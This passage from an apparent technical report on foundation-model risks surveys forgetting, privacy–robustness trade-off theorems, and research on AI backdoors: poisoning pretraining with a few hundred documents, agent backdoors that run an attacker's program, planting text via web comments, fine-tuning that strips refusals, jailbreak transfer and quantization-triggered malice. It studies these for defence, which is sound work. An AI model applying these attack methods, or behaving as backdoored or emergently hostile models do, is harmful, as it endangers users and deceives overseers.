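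Weaker models mostly delete content, whereas the strongest ones mostly keep it but introduce errors, which can be harder to notice. A doctor may see that a letter is missing a dose, but a wrong dose looks just like a right one. Asking another model to check is unreliable. When Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how similar two documents were, its ratings agreed only moderately with their own measure.

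Scores were lower on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. Removing the irrelevant files raised the model's main score from 71.5% to 77.8%. Giving the model tools for editing files and running code lowered the score slightly, although the set-up was basic and a better one might have helped.

These models are now well behind the best, and progress has been fast. Only 16 months separate the versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 in the table. Python was the only one of the 52 fields where most models could already edit with almost no loss. The hospital can avoid some of the compounding by keeping the doctor's original notes and having Larch write every new version from them, not from the previous letter.

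### What fine-tuning overwrites

A model can also lose facts it learned in pretraining. When the law firm fine-tunes its copy of Larch on contracts, the training program changes the weights to make contract language more probable. Some of those weights also help produce the infant dose. Changing the dose would not raise the loss on the contracts, so the program doesn't correct the change. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the late 1980s. The law firm is unlikely to notice the forgetting, because it will test the model on contracts.

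Fine-tuning can also make a model invent more information. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning on new facts reduced hallucination at first and increased it later. The increase came as the model learned the unfamiliar facts, so stopping early avoided much of it. This may be because the training teaches a model to give answers its existing knowledge doesn't support.

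The most direct way to prevent forgetting is to mix some of the pretraining data into the new training data. Larch's maker can do this, but the law firm doesn't have the pretraining data. The firm could use ordinary web text instead, which would help Larch retain common knowledge but would probably contain nothing about the metabolic disease.

Another method penalises changes to important weights. In elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and others at DeepMind introduced in 2017, the training program minimises

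L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

L_new is the loss on the new data, θ*_i is the value of weight i before fine-tuning, and F_i estimates how much the old task depends on that weight. The developer sets λ to decide how strongly to protect old knowledge. If one weight has an F of 100 and another has an F of 1, moving the first by 0.1 adds as much to the penalty as moving the second by 1. But estimating F requires examples of whatever the developer wants to preserve, so somebody has to think to include the infant dose beforehand.

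Many customers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. Biderman and others found in 2024 that models trained this way on code and mathematics learned less than fully fine-tuned models but also forgot less. The firm can remove the additional weights to get the original Larch back, unless it has merged them into the model and kept no other copy. None of these methods guarantees that a particular fact will survive. The firm can compare the infant dose Larch gives before and after fine-tuning, but it can't do this for every fact in the model.

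### Accuracy and information integrity

The US standards agency NIST uses a broader term, information integrity, in its 2024 guidance on the risks of generative AI. The term covers the range of information in a society and how people create, exchange and consume it. High-integrity information is accurate and reliable, separates fact from fiction, opinion and inference, and makes clear what is uncertain and how thoroughly it has been checked. People should also be able to trace it to its original source and see who has handled it since.

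Making a model more accurate would solve only part of this problem. Larch could give a doctor the right infant dose without a source, and she would have no way to tell it from an invented one. It could also write a convincing false article at a user's request, which wouldn't count as an error on any test of recall. When someone posts a paragraph by Larch without saying where it came from, the next reader can't trace the dose back to the medical paper that first reported it, even if the paragraph is entirely correct.

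## Do robustness, privacy and accuracy conflict in principle?

VaultGemma recalls far fewer facts than similar models trained without privacy protections, and filters that block dangerous requests also block some harmless ones. Better methods may eventually fix these problems, but El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* that no method can make a large model both highly accurate and secure, meaning private and resistant to poisoned training data. If they are right, Larch's maker can only choose how much accuracy to give up for security.

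### The case for impossibility

The argument starts with the sources of training data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that English Wikipedia has 4 billion words and the world's books about 10 trillion, while a billion people typing 300 words a day produce in a decade 100 times as much text as the books contain. Developers who want the most accurate model therefore train on what ordinary people write. Some of this text is private, and some comes from people who want to manipulate the model. Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019.

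Honest users also disagree. Some would complete "the greatest tennis player of all time is" with Serena Williams and others with Rafael Nadal, and collecting more text from each of them wouldn't remove the disagreement. This makes malicious users harder to spot. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that training can resist poisoning when most users are honest and each supplies plenty of data from the same source, but they consider these conditions unrealistic for text. They also say that the most accurate models have to memorize their training data.

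Comparing training with taking an average turns these premises into mathematics. At each step, the training program averages gradients from many users, so anyone who can distort the average can distort the model. In the simplest learning problem, each user supplies a vector (a list of numbers), and the loss is the squared distance from the model's weights to that vector. The best weights are exactly the average of the vectors. A method that could securely solve every learning problem could therefore securely compute an average, and researchers have proved limits on how well anyone can do that.

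This rules out a method that works for every learning problem, but predicting text could be easier than the worst case. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call this unlikely, though they don't prove it.

### The privacy bound

Suppose that N users each supply a vector of d numbers, one for each weight in the model, and that no vector is longer than Δ. Let x̄ be the true average and x̂ the estimate that a differentially private procedure publishes. Whatever the procedure, there are some vectors for which

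E‖x̂ − x̄‖² ≥ c · σ(ε, δ) · d Δ² / (N² (log 2d)⁴)

where E is an average over the procedure's randomness, c is a constant and σ(ε, δ) never falls as the privacy guarantee gets stricter. The result comes from *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy from Gaussian Width* (2016).

If each of the d numbers is typically about 1 in size, the vectors have length about √d. Putting Δ = √d into the formula and ignoring the logarithm gives a squared error of about d²/N². El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that an accurate private model needs far more users than weights, which is impossible for a model with a trillion weights, since there are about 8 billion people.

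VaultGemma is consistent with the argument, because it was trained on about 13 protected sequences for each of its billion weights. According to Google's report, *VaultGemma*, its training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or about 13 billion of the 1,024-token sequences that its guarantee protects. A trillion-weight model with the same ratio would need a thousand times as much text.

A better objection is that the logarithm is too large to ignore. For a trillion weights, (log 2d)⁴ is about 640,000 using natural logarithms, so the proven bound is hundreds of thousands of times lower than d²/N², and the constant c is unspecified. The theorem shows how the error grows with model size, but Larch's maker can't use it to calculate how many users would be enough.

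### The poisoning bound

Now suppose that f of the N users are malicious, and that the aim is to estimate the average of the honest users' vectors. No procedure can guarantee a squared error of at most

f² Δ² / (2(N − f)²)

To prove this, let 1,000 users, one of them malicious, each submit a number between −1 and 1. Suppose 999 submit −1 and one submits +1. If the user who submitted +1 is malicious, the honest average is −1. If the malicious user is one of the 999, the honest users submitted 998 values of −1 and one of +1, which average about −0.998. The procedure receives the same numbers in both cases, so it gives the same answer. The two averages are 0.002 apart, so any answer is at least 0.001 away from one of them.

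With f malicious users and a radius of Δ, the two possible averages are 2fΔ/(N − f) apart, so the error is at least fΔ/(N − f) in at least one case. Squaring this gives twice the figure in the theorem, so the theorem holds.

For a model with 10¹² weights and Δ = √d, the radius is a million. If one user in 1,000 is malicious, the formula gives a squared error of about 5 × 10⁵. (El-Mhamdi and colleagues quote 10⁶, which comes from a sharper version of the theorem.) The distance itself is the square root of the squared error, about 708, or 0.07% of the radius. The proof works even for a single number, as in the example, so it doesn't depend on the model being large. The squared error is large here because the calculation assumes that users' vectors get longer as the model grows.

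### Can such a small shift do harm?

An error of 708 spread evenly over a trillion weights would change each one by about 0.0007, when the weights are around 1. But an attacker can put the whole shift into one direction. A random vector of length one million in a trillion dimensions typically extends only about 1 unit in any direction chosen beforehand, so a shift of 708 is about 700 times the typical extent.

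*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024), by one of the paper's co-authors, proves a theorem that formalizes this intuition. In a large model, the gradients of honest examples point in nearly unrelated directions, and each contributes only about 1/√D of its length towards the right answer, where D is the number of weights. Poisoned examples can all push in the same direction. With H honest and P poisoned examples, the attackers should therefore succeed once P√D is well above H.

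Hoang proved this for linear and logistic regression, two of the simplest learning methods, with defences that limit the influence of each gradient. One defence clips long gradients, as DP-SGD does. If

D ≥ 169 H²/P²

then attackers can pick almost any model they like and, with high probability, make it a point where training stops. At one poisoned example per 100 honest ones, this requires about 1.7 million weights, and at one per 1,000 about 170 million. The theorem also assumes that honest data vary equally in all directions, and in the 1-in-100 case it needs some 150 billion honest examples, although Hoang describes a variant for smaller datasets. Experiments with pictures of digits and clothing showed the same trade-off, with smaller models fitting less but giving attackers less to exploit.

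An averaging rule in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) gives some reason to doubt Hoang's suggestion that perhaps no reasonable way of combining gradients would help. The rule's squared error is at most a constant times f/N, the fraction of users who are malicious, times the variance of the honest vectors in their most variable direction. If trillion-dimensional vectors have a variance of 1 in every direction, the radius is still about a million, but with one malicious user in 1,000 the squared error would be at most about 0.001 times the constant. The bound of 5 × 10⁵ doesn't apply to such data, because its proof needs an honest user whose vector is two million units away from those of all the other honest users.

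For most of what Larch learns, there may be no such user. But the few dozen pages about the infant dose differ from nearly everything else in the training data, so a rule that discounts unusual data to resist attackers could discount those pages too. Resisting poisoned data therefore conflicts with keeping rare information whenever the training program can't tell poisoned data from rare data.

### How many directions matter?

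A model with a trillion weights may learn mostly in a few thousand directions. If so, the effective dimension that belongs in the bounds could be far lower than the number of weights.

Dagan, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Dimension-free Private Mean Estimation for Anisotropic Distributions*, proved this for private averages. Let σ₁, …, σ_d be the standard deviations of the data along d perpendicular directions. If these are known, the number of users needed for an error of α is roughly

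n ≈ (σ₁² + … + σ_d²)/α² + (σ₁ + … + σ_d)/(αε)

where the part containing ε is the price of privacy. If the data vary by 1 in each of a trillion directions, the sum in that part is a trillion. If they vary by 1 in a hundred directions and by a trillionth in the rest, the sum is about 101. The procedure gains this by fitting the noise to the shape of the data.

However, the dependence on d is unavoidable when the data vary equally in all directions or when δ must be zero. If the procedure must also estimate how much the data vary in each direction, the number of users needed may still grow with the fourth root of d, which is 1,000 for a model with a trillion weights.

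Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, found that gradients lie mostly in a few directions when language models are fine-tuned, and analysed how this affects private training. Suppose that after the k strongest directions are removed, the greatest remaining gradient length shrinks in proportion to 1/k, so that removing 100 directions leaves at most 1% of the original maximum. The extra loss from privacy then scales as (1/(εn))^(2/3), where n is the number of examples, while the older worst-case bound scales as √d/(εn), where d is the number of weights. With 10,000 examples, 100 million weights and ε = 1, that is about 0.002 against 1, ignoring constants.

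This helps explain why private fine-tuning can work well on large models. But the proof covers only convex problems, where training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and a language model's loss isn't convex. The measurements also come from fine-tuning, when the model has already learned the language. During pretraining, the model has to store millions of unrelated facts, and it would be surprising if a few directions were enough for all of them.

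### Why a model may have to memorize rare cases

The claim that accuracy needs memorization rests largely on *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019), which studies classifiers. In its model, the data consist of many groups, such as images of one bird species from one angle. A few groups are common and a long tail of others are rare, so a dataset will contain only one example from many of the groups.

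Suppose one of these groups makes up about 1/n of all cases. Another member will probably turn up within the next n cases, so the classifier benefits from memorizing the label of the one example it has. If the group is a hundred times rarer, memorizing the example is almost useless. A learner that has seen only one member of each group can't distinguish the rarer group from the more common one, so its best strategy is to memorize both examples.

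Feldman counts the label of an example as memorized if a classifier trained on the full dataset usually gets it right but one trained without that example usually doesn't. Formally, memorization is the difference between two probabilities:

mem = Pr[correct label | trained with the example] − Pr[correct label | trained without it]

His main theorem gives the cost of not fitting such examples:

error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (number of one-off examples it gets wrong)

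Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a group that has appeared exactly once. For 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 groups, where the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i, τ₁ is about 0.47/n and about 17% of the examples are one-offs, meaning the only example from their group. Feldman calculates that, with ten possible labels, the best possible error rate is about 15%, and a classifier that doesn't fit the one-offs would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher. The argument that models must hallucinate some facts also uses counts of one-off examples.

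The theory assumes that group frequencies are unknown in advance and that the learner can't infer the label of a one-off example from the rest of the data. If it could, memorization would be unnecessary. The theory also concerns the best achievable accuracy, and a developer may accept less. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, it is unclear how far such results carry over to typical datasets.

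Remembering a label also requires storing much less than remembering a text. Larch could learn the infant dose without storing any page about it word for word. And the theory treats one-off examples as indistinguishable, but people know more about them than how often they appear. A phone number doesn't help answer other people's questions, so removing it barely reduces accuracy, but an unusual reaction to a drug might be both private and medically useful.

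Differential privacy with a small ε prevents a model from memorizing individual labels, so Feldman's theory predicts that it will reduce accuracy, most of all for rare groups. He cites a 2017 experiment in which private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on a harder set of house numbers.

A private language model tends to invent facts in place of those it failed to learn, though in theory it could just leave them out. Ramesh and colleagues reproduced this in a tiny model that predicts each word from the previous one, trained on 200 statements about which person ate which food where. The more privacy noise they added, the more falsehoods the model produced. Privately fine-tuned models also made fewer correct claims in the articles they wrote than models fine-tuned without noise. Developers could easily miss this, because the private models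 often predicted the test articles better by the usual measure.

### Robust methods can be made private

Resistance to poisoning and privacy have something in common. Both require that a few records can't change the result much. Dwork and Lei proposed in 2009 that robust statistics would be a good starting point for private ones, and Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, gave a general recipe for the conversion:

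1. Take any robust estimator, such as the median.
2. Give each possible answer a score, which is the number of records somebody would have to change for the estimator to produce roughly that answer.
3. Pick an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε × score).

The procedure is private because changing one record changes every score by at most 1, and therefore changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^(2ε). It is accurate because a robust estimator gives bad answers high scores. Moving the median of 1,001 doses above all the recorded ones requires changing 501 records, so such an answer scores 501 and, at ε = 0.1, has a weight of e^(−50.1), or about 10⁻²². With an ordinary average, if a record can take any value, changing one is enough to produce any answer, so wildly wrong answers get nearly the same weight as the right one.

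The recipe doesn't escape the problem of dimension. In d dimensions, a region twice as wide has 2^d times the volume, so there are far more bad answers than good ones. To outweigh them when estimating the average of bell-shaped data to within α, the number of records must exceed, up to constants,

d/α² + d/(αε) + (d log R)/ε

where R limits how far the true average can be from zero. A trillion weights would therefore still call for more than a trillion records, unless the data varied in only a few directions. In general the recipe is also too slow to run, though Hopkins and colleagues found fast versions for some problems, including this one.

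Conversely, earlier work by Georgiev and Hopkins showed that a private procedure is automatically robust if it almost never fails. Corrupting k records multiplies the chance of failure by at most e^(kε), the same limit that applies to k copies of a forum post. A procedure with ε = 1 that fails once in a trillion runs on clean data therefore fails at most 0.05% of the time when 20 records are corrupt. *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (2023) shows that robustness and privacy are essentially equally hard to achieve for problems with few dimensions. For example, with 10,000 records and ε = 0.1, the best private estimate is about as accurate as the best estimate that can tolerate ten bad records. In higher dimensions, the general conversion can lose a factor of d, the number of dimensions.

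Most of this work estimates properties of the population the records came from, whereas El-Mhamdi and colleagues discuss averages of the actual users' vectors. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) shows that the link from robustness to privacy also holds for properties of the actual data.

But robustness alone doesn't guarantee privacy. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) points out that a robust procedure only has to work when the uncorrupted data follow some reasonable pattern, while a private one has to protect people whatever the data look like. A robust procedure may also respond freely to ordinary records, which a private one must hide.

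### When the server can't be trusted

These theorems assume that whoever runs the training may see all the data. Suppose that instead n hospitals train a model together, each with m patient records, and none of them trusts the central server. Each hospital has to add noise before it sends anything, and up to f hospitals may be malicious. Allouah and colleagues proved that the error then grows at least as fast as

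d/(ε² n m²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε² m²) + (f/n) · G²

where G measures how much the honest hospitals' data differ. The part with d is the cost of privacy alone, and the part with G² is the cost of tolerating malicious hospitals alone. The middle part is an extra charge for wanting both, since the noise that protects patients also makes malicious messages harder to recognise.

This conflict between privacy and robustness is proven, but it is small for a large model. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it adds f/d times the error caused by privacy alone, where f is the number of malicious hospitals and d is the number of weights. With ten malicious hospitals and a billion weights, the added error is about a hundred-millionth of the privacy error. Allouah and colleagues also give a training method that nearly achieves the bound for well-behaved convex problems.

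### When robust training leaks more

The robustness discussed so far is to bad training data. Classifiers can also be trained to withstand altered inputs, and experiments suggest that this often harms privacy. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, ran membership inference attacks on image classifiers trained with six such defences, and all six made the attacks more successful. The attackers' advantage over random guessing rose by up to 4.5 times on pictures of faces, 3.5 times on small photographs of objects and animals, and 2 times on pictures of clothing.

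For example, one of their ordinary classifiers was right on 100% of its training pictures and 95% of new ones, while a robust one scored 99% and 87%. If half the pictures were training pictures, an attacker who guessed that the correctly classified ones were in the training set and the rest weren't would be right 52.5% of the time against the ordinary classifier and 56% against the robust one. The robust classifier has to give the right answer for every slightly altered version of each training picture, so each picture has more influence on it. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022) likewise found that robust training makes classifiers memorize pictures they otherwise wouldn't, although it makes little difference to pictures that were already easy to identify.

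*Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) proves, for a simple kind of data, that robust training can either raise or lower the risk of this leak, depending on the size of the alterations and of the training set. These experiments all used image classifiers, so they don't show whether training Larch to resist jailbreaks would make the phone number easier to extract.

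### What is proved, observed and conjectured

The theorems establish trade-offs between robustness, privacy and accuracy, but mostly for averages, classifiers and simple models. It is still a conjecture that these trade-offs extend to every large language model, and the work on effective dimension is a good reason not to treat it as settled.

| Conflict | Status | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy costs more accuracy as the number of dimensions grows | Proved | Averages of worst-case data, or of data that vary equally in all directions |
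| Malicious users can shift any robust average | Proved | Honest users who differ widely |
| Attackers can impose a model of their choice despite clipping | Proved | Large linear and logistic models, under strict assumptions about the data |
| The best accuracy requires memorizing some one-off examples | Proved | Classification with many rare groups whose labels the learner can't infer |
| Wanting both privacy and resistance to malicious participants costs extra | Proved, but small for large models | Joint training through an untrusted server |
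| Training against altered inputs increases privacy leaks | Observed; in theory it can go either way | Image classifiers |
| Private training makes a model invent more facts | Observed | VaultGemma and a privately fine-tuned GPT-J |
| No large language model can be highly accurate, private and resistant to poisoning | Conjectured | – |

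## Which flaws pass from a foundation model to the systems built on it?

If an attacker has planted a backdoor in Larch, the hospital's software has it too, because it uses the same weights. The law firm's copy is harder to predict, because fine-tuning on contracts may have erased the backdoor or left it intact. It may also have erased something the firm wanted to keep, such as Larch's refusal to explain how to make a weapon. Flaws and protections are both patterns in the weights, and fine-tuning can remove either when it adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the new data.

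### Poisoning with 250 documents

Researchers used to measure a poisoning attack by the share of training data the attacker controlled, often 0.1%. For a model trained on ten trillion tokens, that is ten billion tokens, far more than most attackers could write and publish online. If an attack's success depended on this share, larger models would be safer, because they train on more clean text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data.

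The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The team tested for it by comparing the perplexity of the model's text, a measure of how improbable the text is, with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 meant that the text was noticeably worse. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text but was no better protected. One possible reason is that larger models can learn an association from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. Another is that clean text never contains the trigger, so training on it doesn't undo the association. The proven limits on averaging data from malicious users depend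 on the fraction of users who are malicious, but the fraction of poisoned data hardly mattered for this backdoor.

The same pattern held when the team poisoned fine-tuning data for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the Llama experiment, the backdoor made the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how often the backdoor worked.

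Writing gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to plant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complicated behaviours need more documents, or whether the gibberish backdoor survives the fine-tuning that produces an assistant. They also did not test models larger than 13 billion weights. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and it slowly weakened when they continued pretraining on clean text.

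### Does a planted behaviour survive later training?

Hubinger and others showed in 2024 that a backdoor could survive safety training, but they planted it by fine-tuning the model directly, which someone posting text on the web can't do. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, 2024) poisoned the pretraining data instead. They trained models of up to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then trained each model as an assistant on clean data, first with example answers and then with pairs of answers marked to show which one people preferred.

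Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a preference for one of two competing brands, such as Boeing over Airbus. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that makes an agent download and run a program from an attacker's server. In every experiment in the table, poisoned text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data and all later training was clean.

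| Planted behaviour | Trigger needed? | Largest model | After later training | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | yes | 7 billion weights | Survived | Zhang and colleagues |
| Repeating a private prompt | yes | 7 billion | Survived | Zhang and colleagues |
| Answering harmful requests | yes | 7 billion | No measurable effect left | Zhang and colleagues |
| Preferring a product or a false fact | no | 7 billion | Survived | Zhang and colleagues |
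| Preferring a brand | no | 1.3 billion | Shrank from 19.0 to 2.6 percentage points | Graf and colleagues |
| Running an attacker's program | yes | 4 billion | Survived, more strongly in larger models | Hu and colleagues |

Safety training did overwrite the backdoor for harmful requests, although the trigger still often made the model's output break down. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to learn a coherent harmful answer, so a more capable model might keep this backdoor. The gibberish backdoor survived even when poisoned text made up only 0.001% of the data.

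The two experiments on preferences had conflicting results. Graf and colleagues found that about 40% of the planted preference remained after fine-tuning in their smallest model, which had 65 million weights, but less than 15% remained in their largest. Zhang and colleagues found a lasting effect in models several times larger. The experiments used different fine-tuning data and different topics, so it is unclear which difference was responsible.

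Hu and colleagues report the most worrying result, because their agents went through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on real command-line tasks. The triggers they tried were a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, and a company's name in an ordinary file path, which a user's own request might contain. The table shows how often at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command.

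| Model size | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one, and without the trigger they produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. The backdoor was also hard to detect straight after pretraining, because the raw model hadn't yet learned to work as an agent. It appeared after clean fine-tuning taught the model to do so. Someone who tested only the raw model could therefore have judged it safe before the customer's own harmless training made the backdoor usable.

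The attack became much weaker with less poisoned data. When 2,500 documents made up 0.0005% of the data, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Since 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor that produces gibberish, one that runs a command seems harder to plant. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but commercial models are far larger than 4 billion weights, and nobody has published a test at that scale. They also cite the 250-document study as evidence that backdoors survive later training, but that study explicitly left the question open.

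For agents, they recommend checking each command before it runs. This defence works whatever the trigger is, and the hospital could add it without knowing whether Larch has a backdoor.

An attacker who publishes model weights has more options than one who can only post text. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists an attack in which the publisher prepares the weights so that a backdoor emerges only after a user fine-tunes them.

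### Getting falsehoods into the training data

All these experiments put the poison straight into the training set. A real attacker has to get it there through web crawlers and junk filters. Zhang and colleagues estimated that someone could poison up to 0.27% of one training set by editing Wikipedia alone, because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data and an attacker could alter 6.5% of it. But in Dolma 3, a newer collection, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents, and altering 6.5% of those would poison about 0.004% of the total.

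Graf and colleagues looked at comment sections instead. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters for language and quality. The chance that a comment aimed at a random page ends up in the training data is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

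or about 0.13%. At this rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training data would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is within reach of automated spam. The true number may be higher, because Graf and colleagues didn't post anything on real websites, where spam protection could have stopped them. They also tested only one set of filters. Planted advertisements hardly ever got through, because the crawlers' text did not include them.

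There is some evidence of attempts outside the laboratory to influence language models through their training data. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has published millions of articles, probably for this purpose. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by DFRLab, a group that tracks online disinformation, found Pravda material in Common Crawl, the web archive that supplies much of the text for pretraining. It also found signs that models had learned from this material.

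Whether this changes what chatbots tell people is disputed. In March 2025, the company NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* describes a small test a month later, using 13 prompts, in which four chatbots did so in 21 of 416 answers, or 5%. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it. In their test, nearly all the links to Pravda sites appeared in answers to narrow questions that reliable outlets hadn't covered. They concluded that the cause was a shortage of good information, which they call a data void, and not successful poisoning.

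*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by NPR and NewsGuard that used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

Many of these chatbots search the web before they answer, so a false answer may come from a web page rather than the model's weights. If the hospital's version of Larch repeats a false claim from a page it found by searching, taking down the page solves the problem. If Larch learned the falsehood in pretraining, the law firm's copy may have it too, and correcting Larch won't fix that copy.

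The best evidence of influence through training concerns ordinary state media, which governments write for human readers. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in a public training collection matched Chinese state-coordinated media. That is 3.1 million documents, about 41 times as many as matched Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

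To test causation, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on state-coordinated articles. After only 6,400 documents, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems. When commercial models were asked the same questions in Chinese and English, human raters judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. This comparison can't isolate the cause, since Chinese and English text differ in many ways, but its result is consistent with the experiment. The researchers have since repeated the audits on newer models and found the same pattern.

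Rare subjects are probably the most exposed to data poisoning. Larch learned the infant dose from a few dozen pages, so a few hundred pages with a false dose would outnumber the correct ones. The false pages would work without a trigger, so any doctor who asked about the dose could get the wrong answer.

### Weaknesses that run in the family

An attacker who wants to jailbreak the law firm's private copy may never be able to query it, but can download Larch and study that. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps. They developed jailbreaks on several public models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each. The jailbreaks consistently worked better on fine-tuned versions of the model they were developed on than on those of other models.

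Tan and colleagues also found that the original model's internal activity could help predict which jailbreaks would work on models fine-tuned from it. This suggests that the fine-tuned models share the weakness because they still represent text much as the original does. Using the same signals, they built a defence that reduced the transfer of jailbreaks with little loss of ordinary performance. Keeping fine-tuned weights secret therefore protects a firm less than it might expect, especially if it advertises which public model it started from.

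An inherited mechanism can also be weaker in the descendant than in the original. Fetterman (2026), in *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, asked Llama 3.1 8B and Foundation-Sec, a version trained further for computer security, whether scripts were malicious. He interfered with individual attention heads, the parts of a network that pull in information from earlier in the text, and traced the decision to a small group of them about a third of the way through the network. Interfering with four heads removed about 81% of the average margin by which the model favoured "malicious" and changed the verdict in 87 of 293 test pairs.

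Llama already used the same route, so the security training had made an existing detector depend more on particular words common in malicious scripts, rather than building a new one. This improved accuracy on ordinary test scripts. But when Fetterman rewrote malicious scripts to look different but do the same thing, Foundation-Sec missed some in several categories, while Llama missed none. Changing the prompt fixed some of these failures and caused others.

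This example shows that a team can fine-tune a model, see its test score rise, and end up with a less robust classifier than it started with. The usual test would miss the loss of robustness because developers normally draw the test examples from the same source as the training examples. The example covers only one pair of models on one task, so it can't show how common the problem is.

### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

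In 2023, Qi and others showed that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples removed most of its safeguards for less than $0.20. They also found that honest customers can weaken safeguards by accident, since fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets made models refuse fewer dangerous requests, though the effect was smaller.

Qi and others (2024) later explained this by arguing that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. A model that begins with an apology nearly always goes on to refuse, but one that begins by agreeing tends to go on and answer. The law firm's training examples all begin with a helpful answer about contracts, so they teach Larch to start every reply that way, and none of them shows that some requests should be refused.

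Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley and others reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on code with hidden security holes, sometimes gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. A customer who tests the model only on the fine-tuning task would miss this.

The obvious remedy is to mix refusals into the customer's data, as one would mix in general text to prevent forgetting. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes a variant that adds safety examples with a special prefix, which the provider can later add to users' requests to bring the refusals back. Another method trains the original model to tolerate the shifts in its internal representations that fine-tuning causes. A company that runs the fine-tuning on its own servers can require such measures and test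 the result before the customer uses it, but Larch's maker can't require anything of someone who has downloaded the weights.

### Compression and merging

The volunteer who quantized Larch didn't train it on anything, so the new weights are close to the old ones. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the 16 values that 4 bits allow are evenly spaced, those values are about 0.13 apart, and rounding each weight to the nearest one moves it by at most about 0.07. With only 8 values, the limit is about 0.14.

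We expect most flaws and protections to survive small changes and fewer to survive large ones. Hong and others found roughly this in 2024, when they tested compressed language models for qualities such as fairness, privacy and resistance to attack. Models quantized to 4 bits did about as well as the originals, while many models at 3 bits did much worse. Deleting half the weights also did more damage than 4-bit quantization.

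But small changes can be harmful. Egashira and others showed in 2024 that a publisher can prepare a model that behaves well in its original form but maliciously once a user quantizes it. Tests of the original would not reveal the problem. This gap is serious because many people download quantized copies made by someone else.

Merging is easier to analyse when both models come from the same ancestor. Let θ₀ be Larch's weights, θ_A those of the contract version and θ_B those of the medical version. An equal merge is

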